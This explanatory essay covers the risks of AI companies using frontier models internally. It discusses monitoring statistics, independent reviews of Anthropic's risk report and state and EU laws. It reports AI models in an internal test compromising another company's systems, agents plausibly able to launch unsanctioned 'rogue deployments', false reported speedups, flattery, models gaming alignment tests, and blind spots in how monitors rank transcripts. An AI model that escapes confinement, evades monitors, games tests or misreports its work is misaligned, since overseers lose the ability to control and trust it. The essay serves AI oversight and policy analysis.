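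Secrecy creates other problems. Outsiders exposed Sakana AI's false speedups, and public use revealed GPT-4o's flattery. A model that only employees use gets neither kind of scrutiny, and employees may share blind spots with the people who built it. Secrecy also concentrates power. If one company has a system that finds software flaws or plans political campaigns far better than anything available to others, a few people can decide how to use it before anyone else knows it exists. METR gives the example of a model that makes perfectly realistic images. People can learn to distrust images in response only if they know about the model.

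Delaying a model's release may also widen the gap between what a company has and what the public can see. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying release unless the company also delays development and internal use. If a company withholds a model for four months while its research runs at twice the earlier pace, its internal work advances by what would previously have taken eight months. Anyone judging the state of AI from public models would then be that much further behind.

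These arguments use different comparisons. Keeping a model internal is usually safer in the short term than also releasing it, because release adds public risks and leaves most of the internal ones in place. It could be riskier, though, if the company treats internal use as a reason to relax its safeguards or move faster. Keeping a model internal is also riskier than not training it. People who want to stop training and people who want to keep models internal could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about which choice is realistic.

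Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company is responsible for safety from training onward, including when it uses models itself, and may slow down or hold back to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees doubted that executives would put safety ahead of profit.

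### Evidence from inside the companies

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, OpenAI models in an isolated internal test, mainly a research prototype meant only for internal use, compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This harm counts toward L, the harm from leaks in the confinement, so it does not refute the strong thesis, which concerns only optimizers that stay confined.

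A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, is less likely to come from outside use than from internal use. This makes sense because a customer's agent may be able to damage the customer's files, but an agent inside the company may work on the training code, the security systems or the tests for the next model.

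The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the same report raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The report also disclosed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. The filters in the headline are meant to stop models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025 but did not run them on the contractors' chats until April 2026. The company had judged the filters necessary for the public. Contractors are fewer and easier to identify, but a chat with one could still have revealed the same dangerous information.

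Other companies have similar exposure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the agents they were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This does not mean they started one, and a minimal rogue deployment might be easy to shut down. Still, it is surprising that the possibility can't be ruled out for software that writes a company's code.

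According to IT之家, one of Anthropic's monitors checks agents' actions before they are carried out. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People review the roughly 50 with the highest priority.

Those figures show that monitoring is extensive, but not how much gets past it. The number of blocked actions depends on how many dangerous actions agents attempt and on c, the chance that the monitor catches one. If c were 90%, 21,000 correct blocks would mean about 2,300 misses, and if c were 50%, there would be as many misses as blocks. Some of the blocks were presumably false alarms, so there would be fewer misses in either case. Human review also depends heavily on how transcripts are ranked. A dangerous transcript at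 the top of the list will get a person's attention, but one that looks ordinary almost certainly won't, because people see only one flagged transcript in 2,000.

In October 2026, METR staff assessed Anthropic's case that its models were safe enough as of July. Their best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to its alignment training, which is meant to give models the aims their developers want. They did not think the report's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

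The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating. A company can keep a strong safeguard in place as its models improve, though it may have to strengthen it, but it loses the protection of limited capability as it succeeds at its main business of building more capable models. If the heating firm's agent is harmless only because it cannot work out how to override the boiler's safety valve, the firm should expect to need a better valve for the next version.

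The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its work on automated research, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the accompanying assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and publish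 its main conclusions, so readers have an independent judgment but cannot reproduce the reasoning behind it.

More access would not solve the whole problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. An inspector can check whether a boiler's pressure valve opens at the right pressure because engineers agree on what that pressure is. An evaluator inside an AI company has no similar standard and must rely on judgment, so two careful evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same files.

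### What the law requires before release

Some laws on advanced AI regulate putting a model on the market, while others regulate the company that has it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does some of both. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model only when it deploys the model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company.

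Other parts of SB 53 do cover internal use. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks. The public has no right to see the summaries.

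SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, whether or not they have released the model. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without anyone being hurt, but only if it did so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A serious break-in by an unreleased model could meet none of these criteria.

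The law also leaves most of the framework's content to the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its main safety policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework and the changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, but a weak framework does little to restrain a company, even if the law requires the company to follow it.

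The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for training and evaluation. Because it also prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, it would have made some internal uses illegal. Legislators later dropped the prohibition and modeled the act closely on California's approach, which relies on published frameworks. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days.

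Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, mainly adds an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The audit could help oversee internal use, because an auditor can compare what a company wrote with what its staff do. But an auditor who saw only the documents about released products would learn little about the models that staff use every day.

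The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. A company can put an AI system into service by using it itself in the EU, so internal use is not automatically exempt. But the Act's introductory text excludes a model from the duties on general-purpose models if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

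A model that only helps mathematicians look for proofs would probably fit that exclusion. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a chatbot the company sells in Europe is a less clear case. The company could argue that the model is not essential because its programmers were able to write the code before the model existed. A regulator could answer that the company no longer has enough programmers to do without it.

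The EU's AI Act can apply to a model before its release. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a model covered by the Act must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which may be well before the model is finished. The developer must also assess systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. These duties suit a model intended for customers much better than one that a company trains outside Europe, never sells, and uses mainly to build the models it does sell.
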